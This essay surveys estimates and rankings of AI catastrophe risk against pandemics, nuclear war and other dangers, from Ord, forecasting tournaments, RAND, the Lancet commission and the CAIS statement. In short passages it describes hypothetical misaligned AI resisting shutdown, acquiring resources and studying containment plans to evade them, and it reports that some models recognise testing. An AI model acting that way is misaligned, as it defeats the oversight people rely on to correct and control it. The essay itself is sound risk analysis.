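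Researchers have found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. AI systems do misbehave, but there is no accepted way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from such incidents. Estimates therefore rest on judgement, usually broken into steps. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a century. In an interview, Ord explained that he saw about an even chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, an 80 per cent chance that we would remain in charge of our future. Multiplying the 50 per cent chance of building it by the 20 per cent chance of losing control gives 10 per cent.

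The risk of an engineered pandemic is also hard to estimate. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for assessing the risk from laboratory accidents or deliberately designed pathogens.

The contrast between measured and unmeasured dangers is imperfect, because craters show how often large rocks hit Earth but not how often humanity would fail to recover. Ord puts the existential risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 a century. With RAND's eruption rate, this implies that about one supereruption in 67 would be an existential catastrophe, a fraction that can't be measured from rock samples. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* makes the general point that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened. The geological record does put an upper limit on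 the volcano estimate, since eruptions can't end civilisation more often than they occur, but the estimate for AI has no such upper limit and no lower limit.

### AI's rank depends on the size of the catastrophe

The first well-known comparison came from the conference that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. The medians were:

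| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
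| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI ranks seventh out of eight in the first column, which covers a million deaths, and ties for first in the last, which covers extinction. The participants apparently thought that if AI killed a billion people it would go on to kill everyone, whereas for natural pandemics the median is a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. So even if they trusted the same respondents, a government planning for a million deaths would have had little reason to look at AI, while a philosopher worried about extinction would have started with it.

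The participants also answered a separate question about the overall risk of extinction by 2100, and their median estimate was 19 per cent. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which would have raised the medians if any of them meant zero. The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, so they were not a neutral sample. The questionnaire didn't include climate change, but several people wrote it in.

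Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI for first place in the 2008 survey, but Ord's table, published twelve years later, has no separate row for them. I know of no measurement in between that showed nanotechnology to be safe. The people who make these lists seem to have become less interested in it. That should lower confidence in the 2008 AI figure, which came from the same respondents using the same kind of evidence.

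In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 specialists in these dangers and 89 superforecasters, people who had predicted world events with unusual accuracy. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an early notice, reverses the two numbers.) Over four months, participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Because the answers to the long-range questions might not be known until 2100, the organisers also scored participants on those questions by how well they predicted other people's forecasts.

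AI's rank again changed with the number of deaths being forecast. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and gave AI about 2 per cent. For extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, they gave AI 0.4 per cent and nuclear war less than 0.1 per cent.

### Specialists against superforecasters

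The AI specialists put the probability of a tenth of humanity dying at 12 per cent and the probability of extinction at 3 per cent, about six and eight times the superforecasters' estimates respectively. The gap remained after months of discussion that the organisers had designed to change minds.

There is a decent argument for preferring either group. People who believe that AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists will lean towards alarm. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about ordinary politics and economics that resolved within months or a few years. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which doesn't help much with an event that has never happened.

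The Forecasting Research Institute later scored both groups on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Overall, the specialists and the superforecasters did equally well, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and expected climate technology to improve more than it did.

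This removes the simplest reason for siding with the superforecasters, their better forecasting, but it doesn't show that the specialists' 3 per cent is right. If AI is advancing faster than both groups expected, more of any danger it poses will fall before 2100, which is some reason to raise both figures. But a forecaster who misjudged how soon machines will become capable could still be right about whether capable machines would kill us. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now four years old, and the field has changed enormously since then.

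### The row that decides Ord's total

Ord's table in *The Precipice* is probably the best-known ranking of this kind. The figures are one person's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, a category that includes more than extinction. The right-hand column, added here, gives the combined risk if only that row's risk were ten times smaller.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Total if this row were ten times smaller |
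|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 9.6% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 15.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 15.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 16.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 17.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 17.8% |
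| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 17.8% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 17.8% |

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each catastrophe (0.9 for AI, 29/30 for an engineered pandemic, and so on) gives a probability of about 0.822 of avoiding them all, which leaves a total risk of 17.8 per cent. Ord rounds his own total to 1 in 6, or 16.7 per cent. The multiplication assumes that the dangers are independent, which they aren't quite, and a pathogen designed with AI could arguably belong in two rows.

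Replacing Ord's 1 in 10 for AI with 1 in 100 raises the product to 0.904 and lowers the total from about 18 per cent to about 10. The 1 in 100 figure lies between the extinction estimates of the two groups in the tournament. Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Varying only the AI figure within that range gives totals from 12 to 36 per cent.

The total is much less sensitive to the estimates for dangers with a longer record. If nuclear war were ten times more likely to end in an existential catastrophe, the total would rise by less than one percentage point. The seven smallest rows, which include every natural danger along with nuclear war and climate change, add up to about 0.3 per cent. Nearly all of the "1 in 6" comes from AI, engineered pandemics and two rows for miscellaneous human-made risks, one of which covers dangers that nobody has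 thought of yet. People who quote the total as a verdict on asteroids, nuclear war and climate change as well overstate its breadth.

The effect is partly due to Ord's threshold. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance that something would kill a tenth of humanity at about 9 per cent. AI accounts for only about two of those nine percentage points, so dividing AI's share by ten would still leave a total of about 7 per cent.

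### Official assessments with and without probabilities

The United States made assessing catastrophic risks a legal duty when the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security had one year to send Congress a detailed assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk, and must send a new one every ten years. Each report should include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It should also include these estimates for each threat "where reasonably feasible and credible".

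Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that the Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It therefore leaves out the permanent tyrannies and stagnations that Bostrom had included. Among the subjects on which the Secretary must consult experts, the U.S. Code names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from "emerging technologies", but it has no separate entry for AI. The department asked RAND to cover AI as the sixth hazard. The grouping clearly had an effect here, because a statute about catastrophes in general obliged the department responsible for emergency management to commission an assessment of AI.

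Willis and colleagues delivered that assessment in late October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. They declined to give a probability for an AI catastrophe because they considered the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and dependent on human decisions that nobody has made yet. They wrote that formal methods for getting estimates from experts would probably not help with a danger so new, and that they would have had low confidence in a probability from any source. Their second reason was that comparing the six hazards mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal", because the hazards come from such different processes and the kinds of evidence for them differ so much.

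Instead, they ask the same questions about every hazard. What chain of events leads to disaster? What would it do to human lives, ecosystems, social order and people's basic capabilities? What could anyone do about it, and how good is the evidence? Under this format, a danger can count as catastrophic even if it kills few people, for instance because it brings down governments. That suits AI better than a death count does. The format also leaves room to weigh risks against benefits, which a society has to do for AI but not for asteroids.

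The Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, used yet another unit, the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. News outlets covered the commission's work in October 2026, reporting that experts had assessed 17 threats and found two that could end humanity by 2100. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the commission compares a plausible best and a plausible worst future for each threat between 2025 and 2100, and takes the difference as the loss that policy could prevent.

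*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the fifteen threats that qualified as major catastrophes by passing a billion preventable DALYs. They include pandemics, climate change, smoking and poor education, and obesity is the largest at 23.1 billion. COVID-19 caused about half a billion. The totals overlap, since the same person can be poor, overweight and a smoker, so they can't simply be added together.

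The two threats with "extinction potential" are nuclear war followed by famine and the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. Anderson reports that the commission took its odds for AI from the 2022 tournament, which gave 0.4 and 3 per cent. The commission had no new evidence on those odds, so its report shouldn't count as independent confirmation of them. The figures also don't quite fit the commission's category, because they are for extinction driven by AI rather than by people using AI maliciously.

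AI's rank above obesity depends on the special weight people give to extinction. Suppose, very roughly, that extinction took 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion DALYs in total. A 0.4 per cent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 1.3 billion DALYs, and a 3 per cent chance would mean 9.6 billion. These estimates are certainly too low, because they leave out people not yet born and lesser disasters involving AI. Both exceed the commission's threshold for a major catastrophe, but they are well below the figure for obesity.

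The commission left out supervolcanoes and asteroids as too unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things, because nobody has made them yet and it was too early to quantify the danger. An AI capable of ending humanity doesn't exist yet either, so it's not obvious why the commission included it, except that forecasters had already estimated its probability.

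### From a probability to a priority

Effective altruists compare causes by multiplying three factors, so a likely catastrophe isn't automatically the best one to spend money on. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, and it is the only factor that takes probability into account. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem has now, and the fewer it has, the larger the percentage increase from each extra dollar.

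By Ord's estimates, AI is a hundred times larger in scale than nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear security gets ten times as much money as AI risk and that doubling the budget would solve the same share of either problem. An extra dollar would then do a thousand times as much good if spent on AI. If the probability for AI is lowered to 1 in 100, the advantage drops to a hundredfold. It is about fiftyfold with the superforecasters' odds of extinction, and only about fivefold with their odds of losing a tenth of humanity. On that last measure nuclear war is the bigger danger, and AI stays ahead only because of the assumed gap in funding.

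Neglectedness therefore matters a great deal to anyone who doesn't accept Ord's figure, but claims about it go out of date quickly. The argument that AI safety lacked money was much stronger in 2015 than it is now, after the recent growth in grants.

Tractability is the weakest of the three. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, reviewed global catastrophic risks as a possible cause and admitted that it had no strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce them. The participants in Oxford disagreed about whether governments should fund work on technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. Some advised against it, and others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got there first. RAND's list of countermeasures for AI includes safer systems, human oversight and a pause in development, but under response and recovery RAND notes only that the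 category does not apply, given how uncertain the outcomes are. For volcanoes, by contrast, there is good evidence that supereruptions happen but no credible way to prevent one.

The rankings' effect on funding is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety before Ord's table or the tournament existed. Their influence on other rankings is easier to see, as in the *Lancet* commission's use of the tournament.

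### Are the numbers too precise?

*Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, a review of solar storms, supervolcanoes, pandemics and misaligned AI, concludes that AI probably carries the highest risk of the four. It also finds AI's potential disasters the hardest to predict. Critics of these rankings think the second finding undermines the first. Readers who see "1 in 10" in the same column as "1 in 1,000,000" will assume that both came from the same sort of calculation. People who quote Ord's total rarely include his warning that his estimates could be off by a factor of three. Forecasters also can't find out whether they are bad at estimating extinction risk, because no one can check a forecast of extinction and learn from the result.

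Defenders reply that people who decline to give a number are still making a judgement. A funder that supports AI safety and ignores volcanoes has already decided that AI is likelier, worse or easier to address, and a number lets others examine and dispute that decision. One reader may take "deeply uncertain" to mean one in five, and another may take it to mean one in ten thousand. Writing numbers down also makes some errors detectable. The Forecasting Research Institute could show that both groups had underestimated AI progress only because the groups had recorded their forecasts three years earlier.

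RAND's assessment is a good test of that reply because RAND thought hard about leaving the probabilities out. It still reported that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been increasing. It also recommended that governments draw up plans and strategies where adequate evidence supports the assessment, and fund research to reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. For AI, that mostly means doing more research first. This may be sensible, but the defenders are right that it depends on the size of the danger, which is unknown. Putting research first would be a poor decision if the chance of disaster were 10 per cent and a good one if it were one in a million. But RAND's step-by-step accounts of how a disaster might unfold help people find places to intervene, which a bare percentage can't do.

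It would be better to give a range and then check which conclusions hold across all of it. AI ranks above supervolcanoes for nearly anyone who accepts any of these estimates, since even the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent for extinction is about forty times Ord's figure for supervolcanoes. Its rank above nuclear war is much less certain, and depends on which group of forecasters is asked and whether they are estimating the chance of losing a tenth of humanity or all of it.

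## AI as a separate danger or a cause of the others

AI is harder to place on a list of separate dangers than an asteroid impact is. It could cause a catastrophe on its own, people could use it to start a pandemic or a war, and it could weaken the institutions that deal with emergencies. It could also help against the other dangers.

### Which row does a disaster belong in?

Loss of control is easy to classify as a separate danger. In a thought experiment that Bostrom made popular, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, partly so that nobody can switch it off. It may not need a pathogen or a warhead to do this, so the disaster can only be listed under AI.

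Suppose a small group uses an AI system to design a virus and then releases it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, called this possibility speculative, but pointed to AI's success in working out how proteins fold. The deaths seem to belong under engineered pandemics, because people would die of a disease and the defences would be vaccines and quarantines. But if the group could not have made the virus without AI, the case for counting the deaths under AI is equally good. The *Lancet* commission did this when it included biological weapons under the malicious use of AI.

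AI could also help start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. Garcia (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that AI in early-warning systems could make false alarms more likely. AI elsewhere in the command system could speed up a crisis until leaders feel they must authorise a response before they understand what is happening. The Global Challenges Foundation, which published Garcia's chapter, gives "AI in military decision-making" its own entry, whereas a list sorted by weapon would put this danger under nuclear war.

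When AI does damage by weakening institutions, a list of dangers may not show its contribution at all. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to false claims about vaccines that spread during COVID-19 on social media, where AI systems choose much of what people see. If a future virus killed far more people because many no longer trusted health authorities, it would still count as a natural pandemic.

The list also has no place for disasters that AI prevents. A single use of AI might lower one risk on the list and raise two others. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which might help to catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same surveillance might help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. It might also reveal where a country hides its nuclear weapons, which would make a first strike more tempting and deterrence less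 stable.

Lists of global dangers differ on whether AI is a separate danger or a cause of others. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of such lists, cites a review that found AI among the eight dangers mentioned most often in 31 books and 7 reports. A 2023 report for the United Nations disaster office left AI out of its ten hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe, and treated it, like climate change, as a driver of many of them. In 2024 a panel of 32 scientists looking for neglected risks included AI in several entries, such as one on nuclear weapons systems and another on bioengineering arms races.

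### Counting one pandemic twice

Which row a risk goes in matters when someone adds up the risks or divides money between them. Ord estimates the risk at 10 per cent for AI and about 3.3 per cent for engineered pandemics. If two fifths of the pandemic risk depended on AI, a share chosen only for illustration, that part would be about 1.3 percentage points. The last line of the table shows how much of a $100 million budget would go to pandemics if a funder divided it in proportion to the two rows.

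| | Shared part filed under pandemics | Shared part filed under AI | Shared part counted in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.0% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Sum | 13.3% | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| Money for pandemics | $25 million | $15 million | $23 million |

Moving the shared part to the AI row leaves the total risk unchanged but cuts funding for pandemic work by $10 million, or 40 per cent. That would be a mistake if the best defence were faster vaccine production, which helps whether or not anyone used AI to design the virus. In the last column, AI specialists and pandemic specialists both count the shared part, so the total is 1.3 points too high.

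But counting it in both rows is right if the question is how much risk each remedy would remove. An attack of this kind needs both a capable AI system and a laboratory, so taking away either would stop it. Perfect AI safety, covering misuse as well as loss of control, would therefore remove 11.3 points of risk, and perfect control of engineered pathogens would remove 3.3. A funder choosing between the two would want these figures and the cost of each remedy. Both figures include these attacks, so adding them together would count that risk twice.

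### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose treating AI as a risk factor, a term they take from Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it is not one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might recover from the war, but it might lead the countries involved to build or use much worse weapons.

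Their argument doesn't require superintelligence, or even human-level AI. Their diagram has arrows from present and near-term AI to its effects on governments, companies, citizens, cybersecurity and social media, and from there to six sources of existential risk. Rivalry between states has the most connections and affects five of the six. An AI arms race might make a nuclear first strike more likely, for example, or draw attention away from other threats. It might also lead developers to cut corners on safety when they build more general systems.

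The arrows in the diagram don't show how large each effect is, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen admit that any conclusions from it about which effects matter most are "speculative at best". They also largely leave out AI's benefits, so readers can't use the diagram to judge whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

Existing estimates suggest that the risk-factor view matters more to people who want to prevent very large disasters of any kind than to people concerned only with extinction or permanent ruin. Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war is a hundredth of his estimate for unaligned AI, so nuclear war would add little to the risk from AI even if AI were behind all of it. Engineered pandemics could add more. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. If AI were behind half of that nuclear risk, its indirect contribution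 would be about as large as the risk they assigned to AI directly.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides AI risk by how the catastrophe comes about. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is the paperclip machine. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

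The paper's main scenario is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fakes have ruined public debate, criminals break into homes through household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A list of separate hazards would leave out most of the earlier troubles, because none of them is a global catastrophe by itself.

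Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent. According to *What could go wrong?*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of human extinction concludes that wiping everyone out is very difficult because most catastrophes leave survivors somewhere, though he takes seriously the possibility that cascading failures of power and food supplies could do it. The objection is much weaker against another version of the argument that Kasirzadeh also allows, in which the result is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, since long blackouts on three continents could plausibly kill ten million people.

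A bigger problem is the size of the scenario's trigger. According to the accumulative hypothesis, a modest shock could bring down a society that is already weak enough. But a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is so large that it might be catastrophic for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from the earlier damage.

Another objection is that nobody could keep track of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to find the thresholds beyond which society can't recover. But Kasirzadeh leaves setting them to future work, and until then almost any harm from AI could count as a step towards collapse.

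The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks is still useful for deciding who should oversee what. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to address decisive risks. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system.

### Boring apocalypses and interacting systems

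Liu, Lauta and Maas had made a broader version of this argument six years earlier, about all existential risks. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake is dangerous only if there are buildings or institutions in the earthquake zone that can't withstand it. Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk has neglected vulnerability and exposure. In a "boring apocalypse", fairly ordinary shocks bring down a society that has become fragile, perhaps because it relies on a few staple crops or a centralised electricity grid.

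This approach makes the choice of row less important. A grid that engineers can restart quickly would help after a solar storm or a cyberattack, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether to list the attack under AI or war.

AI doesn't fit the scheme very neatly, though. Liu and colleagues list "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" among the intended vulnerabilities, meaning those that people keep on purpose. The category also includes the policy of launching nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Governments choose that policy because they think readiness strengthens deterrence, but hardly anyone would choose to have a misaligned AI. AI also appears in their separate table of exposures, so it still falls in more than one place in a scheme meant to improve on the list of hazards.

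Liu and colleagues concede that some hazards are so extreme that people can only address them directly. Their examples are a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable and the shutdown of a simulation in which we live. A superintelligent machine trying to wipe out humanity would arguably belong with these, since a sturdier power grid would do little to stop it. They also acknowledge that their approach has two drawbacks. It brings the long-standing problems of ordinary institutions into the study of existential risk, and the added complexity makes it harder to work out a response.

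Later researchers have gone further in connecting these risks. Jehn and colleagues describe related work on tipping points, systemic risk and "polycrisis", in which several global crises feed one another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* argues that policy thinkers have usually examined technologies in isolation, even though AI can amplify the dangers of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technology. The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* gives the example of new AI hacking tools used against old nuclear command systems, which could lead to a miscalculation.

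The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula close to Liu's, multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. It argues that AI may raise all three at once by making attackers more capable, making systems harder to understand, and leaving people less time to contain a failure. The report draws on two rival theories of accidents. Normal accident theory holds that serious failures are bound to happen in complex systems so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can diagnose it. Research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, suggests that careful people can run dangerous systems safely for long periods. The federation doubts that competing AI companies and their many customers can maintain such discipline.

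All this work is much better at finding connections than at ranking them. If every danger affects every other, a government with a limited budget still doesn't know where to start.

### The case for a separate row

The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the first atomic bombs, now leans towards treating AI as a cause of other dangers. Its *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*, which Angela Kellett wrote in August 2026, says that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing ones. Kellett, who started out in nuclear non-proliferation, was describing the result of an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute, which helped to pay for it. The project's meetings paired AI with biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and military use. Participants were likely to conclude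 from these pairings that AI changes those dangers, so the finding partly reflects how the organisers divided up the subject.

*Converging Risks*, the main product of the same project, leaves more room for AI as a danger in its own right. It notes that if AI may become an actor, ordinary frameworks for misuse "start to look incomplete". This is the best reason for keeping a separate row for AI. A sufficiently capable AI system with a goal of its own might study a government's plan to contain it and look for a way around it. A virus can evolve, but it has no aims and can't study a vaccination plan, and a warhead stays where people put it.

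Kasirzadeh sets out two claims that support this worry. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, so its intelligence wouldn't make it kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Such a machine might also escape checks that exist in nature. Predators that eat too many of their prey begin to starve, but a machine that acquired more computing power would get better at acquiring still more and become harder for people to stop.

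An adversary that adapts also makes the formulas less reliable. If risk is simply a product, halving society's vulnerability should halve the risk, but a planner that finds one route closed will look for another. The federation makes this point about attackers in general. Good test results are also less reassuring for an AI model than for a warhead because, according to the federation, some models recognise when people are testing them.

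Other dangers in the group also involve adversaries who plan and adapt, such as generals and terrorists. AI would differ because the technology itself would do the planning, possibly better than the people trying to stop it. This argument shows only that the defences would have to be different, not how likely it is that anyone will build such a system or that its goals would be dangerous.

An assessment that treated AI purely as a risk factor would leave out the paperclip disaster, because that disaster doesn't happen through any of the other listed risks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't go that far, since they keep unaligned AI among their six sources of risk. Neither does Kasirzadeh, who wants separate measures for decisive and accumulative risks.

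A sensible compromise would be to keep a row for loss of control and count misuse of AI under the disaster it causes. Each of the other rows could include a note of how much of its risk depends on AI, as long as these amounts aren't added to the total, which already includes them. If an AI system that had escaped control released a virus, the pandemic would count under loss of control, because the system could try something else even if vaccines ended the pandemic.

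## Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war in public

Campaigners and reporters have only a few lines to explain the danger of AI, and they usually compare it with catastrophes that people already fear. The best-known example is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023.

### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other societal ...". More than 350 people signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

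David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, has told Canadian members of parliament that he initiated the statement. He had worried about extinction from AI since about 2012, and found that researchers treated the subject as taboo and feared that raising it would hurt their careers. CAIS likewise said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously, so that each expert would know the others did too.

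CAIS deliberately kept the statement to 22 words. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), a *New York Times* article, reports CAIS director Dan Hendrycks's reasoning that a short sentence could unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies, while a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread to staff at the big AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's letter two months earlier had proposed a policy, the six-month pause, and drew more than 1,000 signatures, but few from those companies. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suited a statement that proposed no policy, because it suggests how much effort AI risk deserves without saying what anyone should do.

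Hendrycks came closest to explaining the choice of pandemics and nuclear war in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", he said, so the world should set up institutions for AI before it gets caught off guard again. He used nuclear war as an example of success, because countries had cooperated to reduce the risk, and said AI would need the same level of effort. These remarks show how CAIS used the comparison, but not who picked the two examples or which others the drafters considered.

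The press release also made a stronger claim than the sentence it announced. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's article described AI as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, whereas the sentence used the much vaguer word "alongside". *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that polled Americans about the sentence, distinguishes three readings of it. The sentence could mean that AI is just as important as the other two dangers, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs in a wider portfolio of risks. Someone could easily accept the last reading and reject the first.

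### Why the statement left out climate change

CAIS gave no reason in its press release for leaving out climate change. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed the statement, and CAIS advertised the climate scientists in its coalition, so a lack of support from climate experts can't explain the omission.

People discussing the statement online soon began guessing why it left out climate change, and most were sympathetic to the choice. Some thought that mentioning climate change would have provoked both political sides in the United States, because the right might have dismissed AI risk as one more political cause and the left might have felt that the comparison belittled climate change. Others argued that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction, or that AI has more in common with nuclear and biological dangers because fewer actors are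 involved and the harm could come suddenly. A few regretted the omission. They said that climate change was the one danger the world was making a serious effort to address, so asking for AI to get as much attention as pandemics was not asking for much.

Later polling fits the political guess. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of American adults, 56 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans put nuclear war among the most likely causes of human extinction. For climate change, the figures were 56 per cent of Democrats and 12 per cent of Republicans. Anyone who wanted signatures and sympathy from both parties had a good reason to name nuclear war and leave out climate change. But the poll came two years after the statement, and it is evidence of public opinion, not of the drafters' motives.

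The guess about extinction is weaker than it looks, because Toby Ord's table lists the same odds of existential catastrophe for nuclear war and climate change. Someone choosing examples strictly by those odds would have kept both or dropped both.

Suddenness fits only one view of AI risk, and not every signatory held that view. Kasirzadeh, one of the signatories, later compared some AI risks to the buildup of greenhouse gases.

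Climate change came up in responses to the statement even though the statement did not mention it. One critic quoted in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* spoke of putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", as if the statement had named both. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* listed climate effects among the harms that critics already blamed on AI, because of the resources AI systems consume.

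### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had grouped these dangers, along with climate change, for years. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) pointed out that the *Bulletin*'s website ran its story on the CAIS statement under "Disruptive Technologies", beside tabs for nuclear risk, biosecurity, climate change and the Doomsday Clock. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with the *Bulletin*'s editor, treated AI as "an existential story" for journalists, much as nuclear war had long been.

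AI entered the Doomsday Clock announcements gradually. In 2020, when the *Bulletin* moved the hands to 100 seconds to midnight, it still described nuclear war and climate change as the two main dangers, with online disinformation making both worse. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, featured prominently in the January 2024 announcement. Without taking a side, the *Bulletin* reported that respected experts feared an existential risk and that others thought such claims distracted from immediate threats. The January 2025 announcement concentrated on military uses of AI, including whether machines might one day take part in decisions about nuclear weapons.

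In January 2026 the *Bulletin* set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been and four seconds closer than the year before. It cited AI as one reason, along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The *Bulletin* publishes a single setting for all of these, so nobody can tell how much of the four-second change is due to AI. The Clock announcements regularly include AI in a news event about nuclear war, but mostly present it as a risk factor for other dangers, whereas the CAIS sentence presents AI as a danger in its own right.

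### Explaining AI doom through disease and war

In 2023, Hendrycks himself treated pandemics both as a risk to compare with AI and as something AI could cause. The sentence sets AI beside pandemics, but when a CBS reporter asked him how AI might endanger society, his list included AI-made bioweapons deadlier than any natural pandemic, as Bova reported in *Entrepreneur*.

In September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic publicly discussed the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quoted one of them, Jacob Coxon, who wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Coxon, who resigned over the conduct of Anthropic and its competitors, also admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios.

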